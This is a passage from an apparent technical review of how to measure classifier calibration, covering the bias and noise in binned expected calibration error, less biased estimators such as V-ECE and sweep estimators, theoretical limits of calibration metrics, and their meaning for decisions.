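Roelofs and colleagues based their simulations on the outputs of ten real networks: a ResNet-110, a ResNet-110 with stochastic depth, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet-40 on each CIFAR dataset, and a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, calculated the true calibration error from them, and drew 1,000 artificial test sets of each size.

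The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and generally shrank as the true error grew. With 5,000 examples and 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier could still have a measured error of about 2%. The noise calculation gives a similar floor of 2.2% when confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.8 drops out of that calculation because these simulations used the root-mean-square version of the error.

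With 200 examples, a measured ECE of 12% could mean a true ECE of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidences. Two classifiers with the same measured ECE can therefore differ substantially in calibration.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how much data it takes to detect miscalibration with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, the true error had to exceed 10% to be detected. They also warn against adding a simple estimate of calibration error to the training loss when each batch has fewer than about 1,000 examples, because the noise floor can be as high as 11% with 128 examples, 15 bins and an accuracy of 0.8.

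Equal-mass bins gave consistently less biased estimates than equal-width bins, but the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less concentrated near 1. With squared gaps, noise in each occupied bin adds about p(1 − p)/n to the average, where p is the bin's true accuracy and n is the total number of predictions, however few of them the bin holds. Equal-width binning creates many sparse bins at middling confidence, where p(1 − p) is large, while equal-mass bins mostly lie close to a confidence of 1, where it is small.

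This advantage should be weaker for the usual ECE, which uses absolute gaps. With absolute gaps, the noise a bin contributes is proportional to the square root of the number of predictions in it, so a sparse bin adds less noise than a full one with the same accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues left absolute gaps to future work.

The bias can also affect the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, the researchers compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes. They used fitted curves to estimate the true calibration error after each method. The method with the lowest ordinary binned ECE also had the lowest estimated true error for three of the ten networks, about as often as expected from choosing at random.

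The fitted curves only approximate the real networks. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the measured error was 6.7% on the real data and averaged 8.4% on the simulated data. For the DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.1% and 19.7%. These are root-mean-square errors, so they are higher than the ECEs that Guo and colleagues reported for the same designs. The direction of the bias is more certain than its exact size for any one network.

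### Less biased estimators

One remedy is to estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. This works with squared gaps because the expected squared gap equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. The debiased estimator, which researchers developed for weather forecasts, subtracts

acc(1 − acc)/(m − 1)

from the squared gap in each bin, where acc is the bin's observed accuracy. Suppose a bin of 100 predictions has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.84. Its squared gap is 0.0016, and the correction is 0.00136. The remaining 0.00024 corresponds to a gap of 1.6 percentage points instead of 4. With an accuracy of 0.82, the corrected value would be negative. For a calibrated classifier, such negative values offset the positive ones on average.

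Debiasing does not remove the error caused by wide bins. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that, for a miscalibrated model, this remaining bias shrinks as the bins get narrower, at a rate that depends on how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so a fall between neighbouring bins suggests noise. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until some bin has lower accuracy than the one before it, then returns to the previous number of bins. If three bins have accuracies of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, but four have 0.66, 0.64, 0.94 and 0.96, the estimator uses three.

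In the simulations based on real networks, the sweep estimator's average absolute bias was 31% smaller than the debiased estimator's when both used equal-mass bins. The sweep estimator also selected the best recalibration method for seven of the ten networks. However, the comparison favours the sweep estimator because all the fitted accuracy curves rise with confidence, as it assumes. The debiased estimator was clearly better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. For these, four or fewer bins would have been best, but the sweep estimator used more.

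*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) also estimates calibration error, but without bins. The method sorts the predictions by their stated probability and takes neighbouring pairs. For each prediction, it subtracts the stated probability from the outcome (1 or 0). It then multiplies the two differences in each pair and averages the products. The chance errors of separate predictions are independent, so they tend to cancel in the average, leaving roughly the squared gap that the neighbours share. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It can be far too low if the gap swings rapidly between neighbouring predictions, but such swings are unlikely for an ordinary classifier.

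### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Noise is a particular problem when researchers compare calibration with accuracy, because the noise floor depends on accuracy. For example, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE and error rate had a nearly linear relationship among their BiT models on ImageNet after temperature scaling, but whether ECE rose or fell with the error rate depended on the number of bins.

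They explain the reversal by calculating the bias for squared gaps. Across all the bins, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ [αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(1 − 2δᵢ) + vᵢ]

where αᵢ is the accuracy in bin i, δᵢ is the amount by which the average confidence of its correct predictions exceeds that of its wrong ones, and vᵢ is the variance of confidence within the bin. (The statement of the result has 1 − δᵢ, but its proof gives the formula above.) In narrow bins δᵢ and vᵢ are close to zero, so the bias depends mainly on αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. Less accurate models therefore get a larger upward bias, and the difference grows with the number of bins.

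A simplified example with 40,000 images shows that this can reverse a comparison. One model is 75% accurate with a true gap of 1.0 percentage point in every bin, while another is 85% accurate with a true gap of 1.3 points. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error.

| Model | True error | Measured with 10 bins | Measured with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
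| 85% accurate | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

With 10 bins, the more accurate model correctly appears worse calibrated. With 100 bins, it appears better calibrated, although neither model has changed.

This bias cannot have created every trend in the survey. With 100 bins, the larger and more accurate BiT models had higher ECEs than the smaller ones after temperature scaling. Noise inflates the ECE of less accurate models more, so the difference would probably have been larger without it. The bias is a greater concern when accurate models appear well calibrated, as the ViTs did. Minderer and colleagues therefore also compared the model families by NLL and Brier score, neither of which needs bins, and found similar relationships between the families. They recommend looking at accuracy and ECE together. The set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed when the researchers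 calculated ECE differently.

### Measuring how much recalibration helps

Remapping a miscalibrated classifier's probabilities can lower its expected loss. The 2026 V-ECE study by Berta and colleagues starts from this fact, as does the theory of Błasiok and colleagues. With a suitable loss, the largest possible reduction on the whole population equals the calibration error. For squared gaps, that loss is the Brier score. No single proper scoring rule works for absolute gaps, so Berta and colleagues use a loss that changes with the classifier's original prediction.

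For a yes-or-no outcome, the method for absolute gaps amounts to a simple calculation:

1. Divide the test set into five parts, and fit a recalibration map on four of them.
2. For each prediction in the remaining part, use the map only to decide whether the stated probability is too high or too low.
3. If it is too high, record the stated probability minus the outcome. If it is too low, record the outcome minus the stated probability.
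4. Repeat this for each of the five parts, and average all the recorded values.

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 80% to each case in a group, and 70% of the cases are positive. If the map correctly gives a value below 80%, the recorded values average 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, the true gap. If it wrongly gives a value above 80%, they average −0.1. A poor map can therefore lower the expected estimate but never raise it above the true error.

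Binned ECE can be calculated in almost the same way, except that it decides the direction in each bin from the very outcomes it then averages. The recorded values in a bin then never add up to less than zero, which is why noise always pushes ECE up. In V-ECE, the direction comes from other data, so for a calibrated classifier the positive and negative values cancel on average. (The researchers replace a negative final estimate with zero, which brings back a small upward bias.)

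The default recalibration map starts with temperature scaling and then corrects the result with gradient-boosted decision trees. Much simpler maps also work well with two classes when the error is measured with absolute gaps, because a correction of the wrong size does no harm if its direction is right.

### The V-ECE benchmark

Berta and colleagues tested the method using predictions from eight kinds of model on 22 binary and 21 multi-class tabular datasets, which gave 176 binary and 168 multi-class classifiers. The test sets had 915 to 10,177 examples. For each classifier, they used separate data to train TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, to predict the real labels from the classifier's probabilities. They then replaced the real test labels with new ones drawn from TabICLv2's probabilities. This keeps the classifier's real predictions and a realistic pattern of miscalibration,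 but makes the true calibration error known exactly.

The table gives results for absolute gaps on the binary classifiers. The estimation error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true calibration errors. The figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from some in its main text.

| Estimator | Estimation error | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Share of estimates above the truth |
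|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default map | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |

Binned ECE was usually too high, as expected for classifiers with a median true error of 1.2%, and V-ECE was usually too low. Equal-mass bins again did better than equal-width bins, so their advantage is not limited to squared gaps. The difference between V-ECE and equal-mass ECE is described as statistically insignificant in the paper's main text but marked as significant in the appendix. For squared gaps, V-ECE and the debiased estimator have the same estimation error in the appendix, 25%.

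Binned ECE ranked models better than V-ECE did. When the eight models on each binary dataset were ordered by absolute calibration error, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.79 for equal-width ECE and 0.66 for V-ECE. Equal-width ECE also found the best-calibrated model in 59% of cases, compared with 32% for V-ECE. An upward bias that all the models share does not change their order, so an estimator can measure calibration error poorly and still be good at comparing models on the same data.

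V-ECE's clearest advantage is with more than two classes, where it can measure the calibration of the full list of probabilities without binning them. It was the most accurate of the five multi-class estimators, but its median estimate was only about 70% of the true error for absolute gaps and 34% for squared gaps.

TabICLv2's estimates are noisy, which may make the benchmark's artificial accuracy curves rougher than real ones. Most of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the results provide little evidence about how well the estimators measure large calibration errors. All the data were tabular, and the binary tests used the probability of "yes" rather than top-label confidence, so it is unclear how well V-ECE would perform on image networks or language models. V-ECE is also much slower than binning, taking about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 examples, although this is rarely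 a problem in an evaluation.

### Which published differences exceed the noise

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reported an ECE almost 12 percentage points higher for the ResNet than for LeNet, a difference far too large to be noise. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, the noise floor is at most about 1.4% at the ResNet's accuracy and 1.5% at LeNet's. Noise also inflates small calibration gaps more than large ones, so it probably raised LeNet's ECE more than the ResNet's, and removing it would make the difference slightly larger.

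After temperature scaling, the ResNet's ECE of 1.26% is below the highest floor for its accuracy, so the network may have been almost perfectly calibrated. LeNet's 2.02% is not far above its highest floor. On CIFAR-10, the five networks had ECEs of 0.33% to 0.93%, while the floor can be as high as 0.7% for the newer networks and 1.1% for LeNet. The order of these five values is therefore weak evidence about which network was better calibrated. Temperature scaling also leaves a mixture of small positive and negative gaps, which can cancel within a bin, so both biases matter most where the published differences are smallest.

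The later ImageNet survey used more images but also more bins. With 40,000 images in 100 equal-mass bins, a calibrated network with the confidence distribution that Roelofs and colleagues fitted to ResNet-152 would average an ECE of about 0.8%. One of the ViTs in the survey had an ECE of 1.0% after temperature scaling, so much of that value could be noise. The small BiT model's ECEs with different pretraining data differed by at most 0.03 points, too little to detect.

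Small test sets are a greater problem for language models. *ConfidenceBench* used 200 questions and ten bins. At an accuracy of 76%, the noise floor for one run can reach 7.6% if the predictions fill all ten bins evenly, or 5.4% if they fill only five. GPT-5 had an ECE of 6.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.9%, so the test can't show whether either model is noticeably miscalibrated overall.

### What to report with an ECE

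Readers need to know the number of test examples, the number of bins, whether the bins have equal width or equal mass, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared. They also need to know which probabilities the measure covers and whether the researchers recalibrated the model first. Accuracy and mean confidence should accompany the result to show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

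A report should also give the model's noise floor, which is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get by chance. A short simulation can estimate it. The researcher keeps the model's confidences, replaces each real outcome with a random one that is correct with a probability equal to the confidence, and calculates ECE with the same bins. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times. If the measured ECE is below the 95th percentile of the simulated values, the test does not give clear evidence of miscalibration.

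Comparing two models requires a confidence interval for the difference in their ECEs, preferably computed on the same test examples. For a single model, *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* provides an interval for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of bins also helps. If the order of the two models changes between 15 and 100 bins, their ECEs do not support a ranking. In that case, the decrease in held-out NLL after temperature scaling provides a check that does not use bins, although it only detects errors that a single temperature can correct.

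## What mathematics shows about the limits of ECE

A larger test set reduces the noise in ECE, but some of ECE's problems would remain even with unlimited data. Most of the mathematical work on these problems concerns predictors that give the probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no outcome. The results also apply to top-label calibration if the outcome is defined as whether the predicted class is correct.

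### Why a tiny change can create a large error

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that gives both inputs a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it gives the first 0.5 − ε and the second 0.5 + ε, for a tiny positive ε, the two inputs have different predictions, and each prediction is 0.5 − ε away from the observed frequency. The true calibration error therefore jumps from 0 to almost 0.5, however small ε is.

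The same jump can occur when no predicted class changes. Suppose a classifier always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If a tiny change raises its confidence when it is right and lowers it when it is wrong, the true calibration error goes from zero to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Neural networks usually give every input a slightly different output, so Błasiok and colleagues expect the true calibration error of a typical network to greatly overstate how far the network is from being calibrated.

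ECE still jumps when predictions are binned. In the example with two inputs, ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both predictions fall into the middle bin. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and ECE is almost 0.5. Qiao and Zheng (2024) note in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that every bin boundary can cause such a jump.

### What binning can hide

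With unlimited data, the calibration error measured with bins can be smaller than the true error but never larger. In an extreme case from Kumar and colleagues, the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49.

That case requires predictions with confidence close to 0.5. If all the confidences in a bin are close to c and its accuracy is also c, ECE can miss a calibration error of at most 2c(1 − c) in that bin. The error reaches this maximum when predictions at some confidence levels in the bin are always right and those at the other levels are always wrong. The maximum is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.98, so ECE can miss less error in a network that makes most of its predictions with high confidence.

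Temperature scaling produces a continuous range of confidences, so binning can hide some of the calibration error that remains after scaling. Kumar and colleagues conclude that temperature-scaled models are less calibrated than earlier papers reported, and that no finite number of bins is enough to measure the difference. The CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE of 1.26% after temperature scaling therefore doesn't prove that its confidence matched its accuracy at every confidence level.

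Histogram binning avoids this difficulty because it outputs only a few different values, so many test examples share each one. But it needs a lot of data, with the number of examples proportional to B/ε² for a calibration error of ε and B output values. Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a smooth curve first, as Platt scaling does, and then replacing each output with the average of the curve over its bin. This method needs roughly B + 1/ε² examples. With 100 output values and a target error of 0.02, that is about 2,600 instead of 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their experiments with 100 values, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet.

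*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that any recalibration method whose true calibration error is guaranteed to approach zero as data grow must, in effect, output only a small number of different values.

### Why no estimator is always accurate

Even a better estimator than binning cannot always recover calibration error from samples. Suppose a classifier's confidences are all very close to 0.5 and hardly any two are equal. In one population, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. In another, each exact confidence level is either always right or always wrong, with no pattern to which. If no level appears twice in a sample, samples from the two populations look the same. Yet the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 in the first population and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be off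 by at least 0.125 on average in one of them.

Chatterjee and Barber state that if a classifier's outputs cover some interval around c, then for every estimator of the true calibration error and every sample size, there are populations on which the estimator's bias is at least about c(1 − c)/2. Gopalan and Hu add that the number of examples needed to estimate this error can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

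This rules out a guarantee that covers every population at once, but an estimator can still converge to the right answer for any one classifier, as Chatterjee and Barber's method does by comparing neighbouring predictions. The average of its estimates differs from the true squared error by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of examples and V is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls as confidence increases. With V = 1 and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 0.0002, which is the square of a gap of about 1.4 percentage points.

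The method would fail badly on a large sample only if the gap between confidence and accuracy swung up and down thousands of times, which a finite sample cannot rule out. Every published ECE therefore depends on the assumption that accuracy varies fairly smoothly with confidence.

### What zero calibration error leaves out

Even if researchers could measure the true calibration error exactly, a value of zero would not mean that the confidences are useful. As noted earlier, a classifier can achieve zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction.

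An easy way to lower ECE is to replace every confidence value with the classifier's overall accuracy. For example, a calibrated classifier that reports 98% confidence on half its predictions and 62% on the other half is right 80% of the time. Replacing both values with 80% keeps ECE at zero but raises NLL, computed for whether each prediction is right, from 0.38 to 0.50.

On a finite test set, a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, can have a lower ECE than a calibrated classifier whose confidences vary. All its predictions fall into one bin, so with 10,000 examples sampling noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.3% on average. For a calibrated classifier with the same accuracy whose predictions fill 15 bins, that average can be 1.2%.

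*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* warns that recalibration can improve ECE without improving the predictions. The 2024 paper plots calibration together with sharpness, which reflects how well the confidences separate the outcomes. In its comparison of histogram binning and isotonic regression, the trade-off between the two methods was hard to judge from a plot of calibration alone.

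A top-label error of zero also leaves the other classes unchecked, including the aggressive cancer in the earlier diagnosis example.

Errors can also cancel between groups of inputs that receive the same confidence. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence on all photographs and is right on 95% of those taken by day and 65% of those taken at night. If day and night photographs are equally common, its true calibration error is zero. But the 80% overstates its accuracy for anyone who uses it only on night photographs.

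Researchers call the resulting loss of information "grouping loss". It is part of refinement. In the ten-input example of the first section, it was the 0.067 that no remapping of the outputs could remove. In the photograph example, reporting 95% by day and 65% at night would lower the squared error of the confidence by 0.15², or 0.0225. No measure based only on confidences and outcomes can detect grouping loss, because detecting it requires information about the inputs.

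A stricter condition called multicalibration requires calibration within each of many chosen subgroups. Gopalan and Hu explain that, with a rich enough collection of subgroups, a multicalibrated predictor is guaranteed to do about as well as the best predictor in a comparison class, for many different losses at once. The choice of subgroups still depends on the data and computing power available.

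### When the labels are doubtful

ECE counts a prediction as right if it matches the label, so what it measures depends on what the label represents. Tao and colleagues treat the full set of annotators' answers as the truth for ambiguous images.

The ordinary method fits a temperature to labels that record only the annotators' majority answer. If a model already gives that answer more probability than the annotators' votes justify, fitting to these labels pushes its confidence on those images further up. Tao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the fitted temperature is then too low. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with many human labels each, fitting to the majority answers gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to all the answers gave 3.18, so the ordinary method corrected only part of the network's overconfidence. Fitting to one randomly chosen annotator's label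 per image matched the results from the full set of answers.

In other cases there is a single right answer and the annotators sometimes get it wrong. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how such mistakes distort ECE. Suppose an annotator mislabels 10% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones. Among cases to which a perfectly calibrated model gives a 95% chance of "yes", the annotator says yes to only

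0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

so the model looks overconfident by nine percentage points. A larger test set leaves this bias in place, and a majority vote among several annotators does not necessarily remove it.

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Here, subtracting 0.1 from the observed frequency and dividing the result by 0.8 recovers 0.95. Hanada and Futami also estimate unknown error rates from several annotators' labels for the same cases, assuming the annotators make mistakes independently.

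The two approaches can recommend opposite changes. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a label that 86% of annotators chose. Its confidence is too high if the annotators' disagreement reflects real ambiguity, but it may be exactly right if the other 14% made mistakes. The labels and confidences alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

### Measures that change smoothly

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far a predictor is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one, using the average absolute difference between their probabilities. In the example with two inputs, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated and differs from the original by ε. The original's distance to calibration is therefore at most ε, although its ECE is almost 0.5.

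The distance to the nearest calibrated predictor never exceeds the true calibration error. Replacing every prediction with its observed frequency gives a calibrated predictor, and the average change is exactly the true calibration error, but a smaller change may be enough to achieve calibration.

A drawback of using the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor is that predictions and outcomes do not fully determine it, because that predictor may assign different values to inputs that share a prediction. Gopalan and Hu construct two cases with identical predictions and outcomes but different distances. With one choice of numbers, the distance is 0.056 in the first case and at most 0.0056 in the second.

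The smooth calibration error depends only on predictions and outcomes. It is the largest value of

E[w(p) × (y − p)]

where p is the prediction, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is a weight between −1 and 1. The weight may depend on p but cannot change faster than p itself. Without this restriction, w could be +1 wherever predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the largest value would be the true calibration error.

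The restriction prevents nearly equal predictions from having very different weights. In the example with two inputs, the weights for 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the smooth calibration error is only about ε/2. More generally, changing the predictions by an average of δ changes this error by at most 2δ.

If the smooth calibration error is s, the distance to calibration is at least s/2 and at most 4√(2s). When s is 1%, for example, the distance could be anywhere between 0.5% and 57%. Better constants might narrow this range, but Błasiok and colleagues prove that a quadratic gap remains for any measure based only on predictions and outcomes.

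These measures all agree when a network is overconfident at every level, which is the most common case. Suppose its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points. A constant weight of −1 shows that the smooth calibration error is at least 0.10. Any calibrated predictor has a mean confidence equal to the accuracy, so the distance to calibration is also at least 0.10. Neither can exceed the true calibration error, which is 0.10, so all three are equal. The discontinuity therefore cannot explain a large ECE when mean confidence is far above accuracy, as it was for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

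Błasiok and colleagues also suggest repairing binned ECE by shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper bound on the distance to calibration. With 15 equal-width bins, however, the added width is 6.7 percentage points, more than the ECE of many networks.

SmoothECE replaces the bins with gradual averaging. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains, it takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each prediction and averages these differences over nearby confidences with a bell-shaped weight. The method sets the width of the bell by searching for the value that equals the resulting error. In the example with two inputs and ε = 0.0001, SmoothECE is about 0.6%. A different metric with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01, so anyone reporting SmoothECE should specify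 which one they used.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the logits instead. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nσ), where σ sets the amount of smoothing. A larger σ gives a more stable estimate but blurs more detail.

A model that always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy scores zero on every measure, smooth or not, that compares predictions with frequencies. Proper scores such as NLL and the Brier score penalize such a model. They also require no bins, and they cover the classes the model didn't predict when computed from the full list of probabilities. However, a proper score can improve through refinement alone, without better calibration.

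### What calibration error means for decisions

An advantage of the true calibration error over the smoother measures is that it limits the harm from trusting the predictions. Rossellini and colleagues consider a person who must choose between two actions, where one kind of mistake incurs a loss of τ and the other 1 − τ. If the person treats the predictions as true probabilities instead of remapping them in the best possible way, the extra loss is, on average, at most the true calibration error.

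The umbrella example in the first section has this form. Forecasts of 5% on days with a 20% chance of rain raised the average loss by 0.10, which is less than the calibration error of 0.15.

Gopalan and Hu describe a version for any number of actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For the worst such decision, the loss from trusting the predictions lies between the square of the true calibration error and twice that error. An error of 5% can therefore reduce the average payoff by 0.0025 to 0.10. The loss reaches 0.10 if a predictor always predicts 50% when the true frequency is 55%, because someone whose best action changes at 50% can then choose wrongly every time. The loss is close to 0.0025 if the predictions are spread evenly and are all five percentage points too high, because only those near the threshold lead to a wrong choice.

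A small distance to calibration doesn't protect people who act on the forecasts from bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that stay dry and 49.99% on days when it rains. These forecasts are only 0.01 percentage points from a calibrated forecast of 50%. But a person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% carries it only on the dry days. The true calibration error is 50.01%, which reflects these bad decisions.

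The discontinuity thus comes partly from how people use probabilities, since a decision can change abruptly at a threshold. Users can protect themselves by adding a little random noise to the predictions. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with suitable noise, a predictor at distance ε from calibration has a true calibration error of order √ε, and that no other processing of individual predictions gives a better rate. At a distance of 1%, √ε is 10%, so the guarantee is much weaker than the distance alone would suggest.

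*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) likewise notes that some smoothly calibrated predictors do much worse than a simple remapping of their outputs. It studies a weaker guarantee, which compares a predictor with nearby calibrated predictors and becomes looser the farther they are from it.

Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error. For every interval of predictions, they multiply the average gap between prediction and outcome by the share of predictions in that interval. The error is the largest absolute value of this product. A finite sample is enough to estimate it reliably. The extra loss from using the predictions as they are, rather than any remapping that preserves their order, is at most twice this error. The researchers argue that this is the sensible comparison because a remapping that changes the order could lead to unreasonable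 decisions, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

A simulation of 100 runs fitted logistic regression to data whose true curve was partly a parabola. Runs with a small true calibration error tended to have small avoidable losses, as did runs with a small cutoff error. The distance to calibration had only a noisy relationship with the avoidable losses.

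Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the comparison with order-preserving remappings misses some kinds of miscalibration. But they also prove that if someone acts on the exact predictions, no measure can both limit that person's loss in every decision and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated predictor grows.

The proposed solution is to change how people use the predictions. Someone who rounds each prediction to a coarse grid before acting relies on far fewer distinct values, each with many examples behind it. If binned ECE is computed by comparing the rounded predictions with the observed frequencies, the loss of a person who rounds in the same way is at most twice that error.

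The last column of the table gives the rate at which each measure approaches zero for a calibrated predictor as the number of test examples, n, grows. SCDL, a new measure from Bairaktari and colleagues, sets the coarseness of the grid based on the data.

| Measure | Guarantee on losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case decision loss | For anyone who acts on the exact predictions | Does not approach zero |
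| Smooth calibration error | None without taking its square root | 1/n^(1/2) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | After adding noise to the predictions | 1/n^(1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only against order-preserving remappings | 1/n^(1/2) |
| Binned ECE and SmoothECE | After rounding or adding noise | 1/n^(1/3) |
| SCDL | After rounding | (log n)/n^(1/2) |

SCDL has the best rate among the measures with a full guarantee, but its logarithmic factor matters at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, (log n)/n^(1/2) is 0.09 and 1/n^(1/3) is 0.05. The first is smaller only above about 24 million examples. In experiments, though, SCDL varied less between samples than the other measures in most settings.

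These guarantees cover decisions about a single yes-or-no outcome. With top-label confidence, they apply to choices such as whether to accept a classifier's answer or send the case to a person. They do not cover a doctor's choice of treatment when it depends on the probabilities of several diseases, because top-label confidence gives only the highest of those probabilities.
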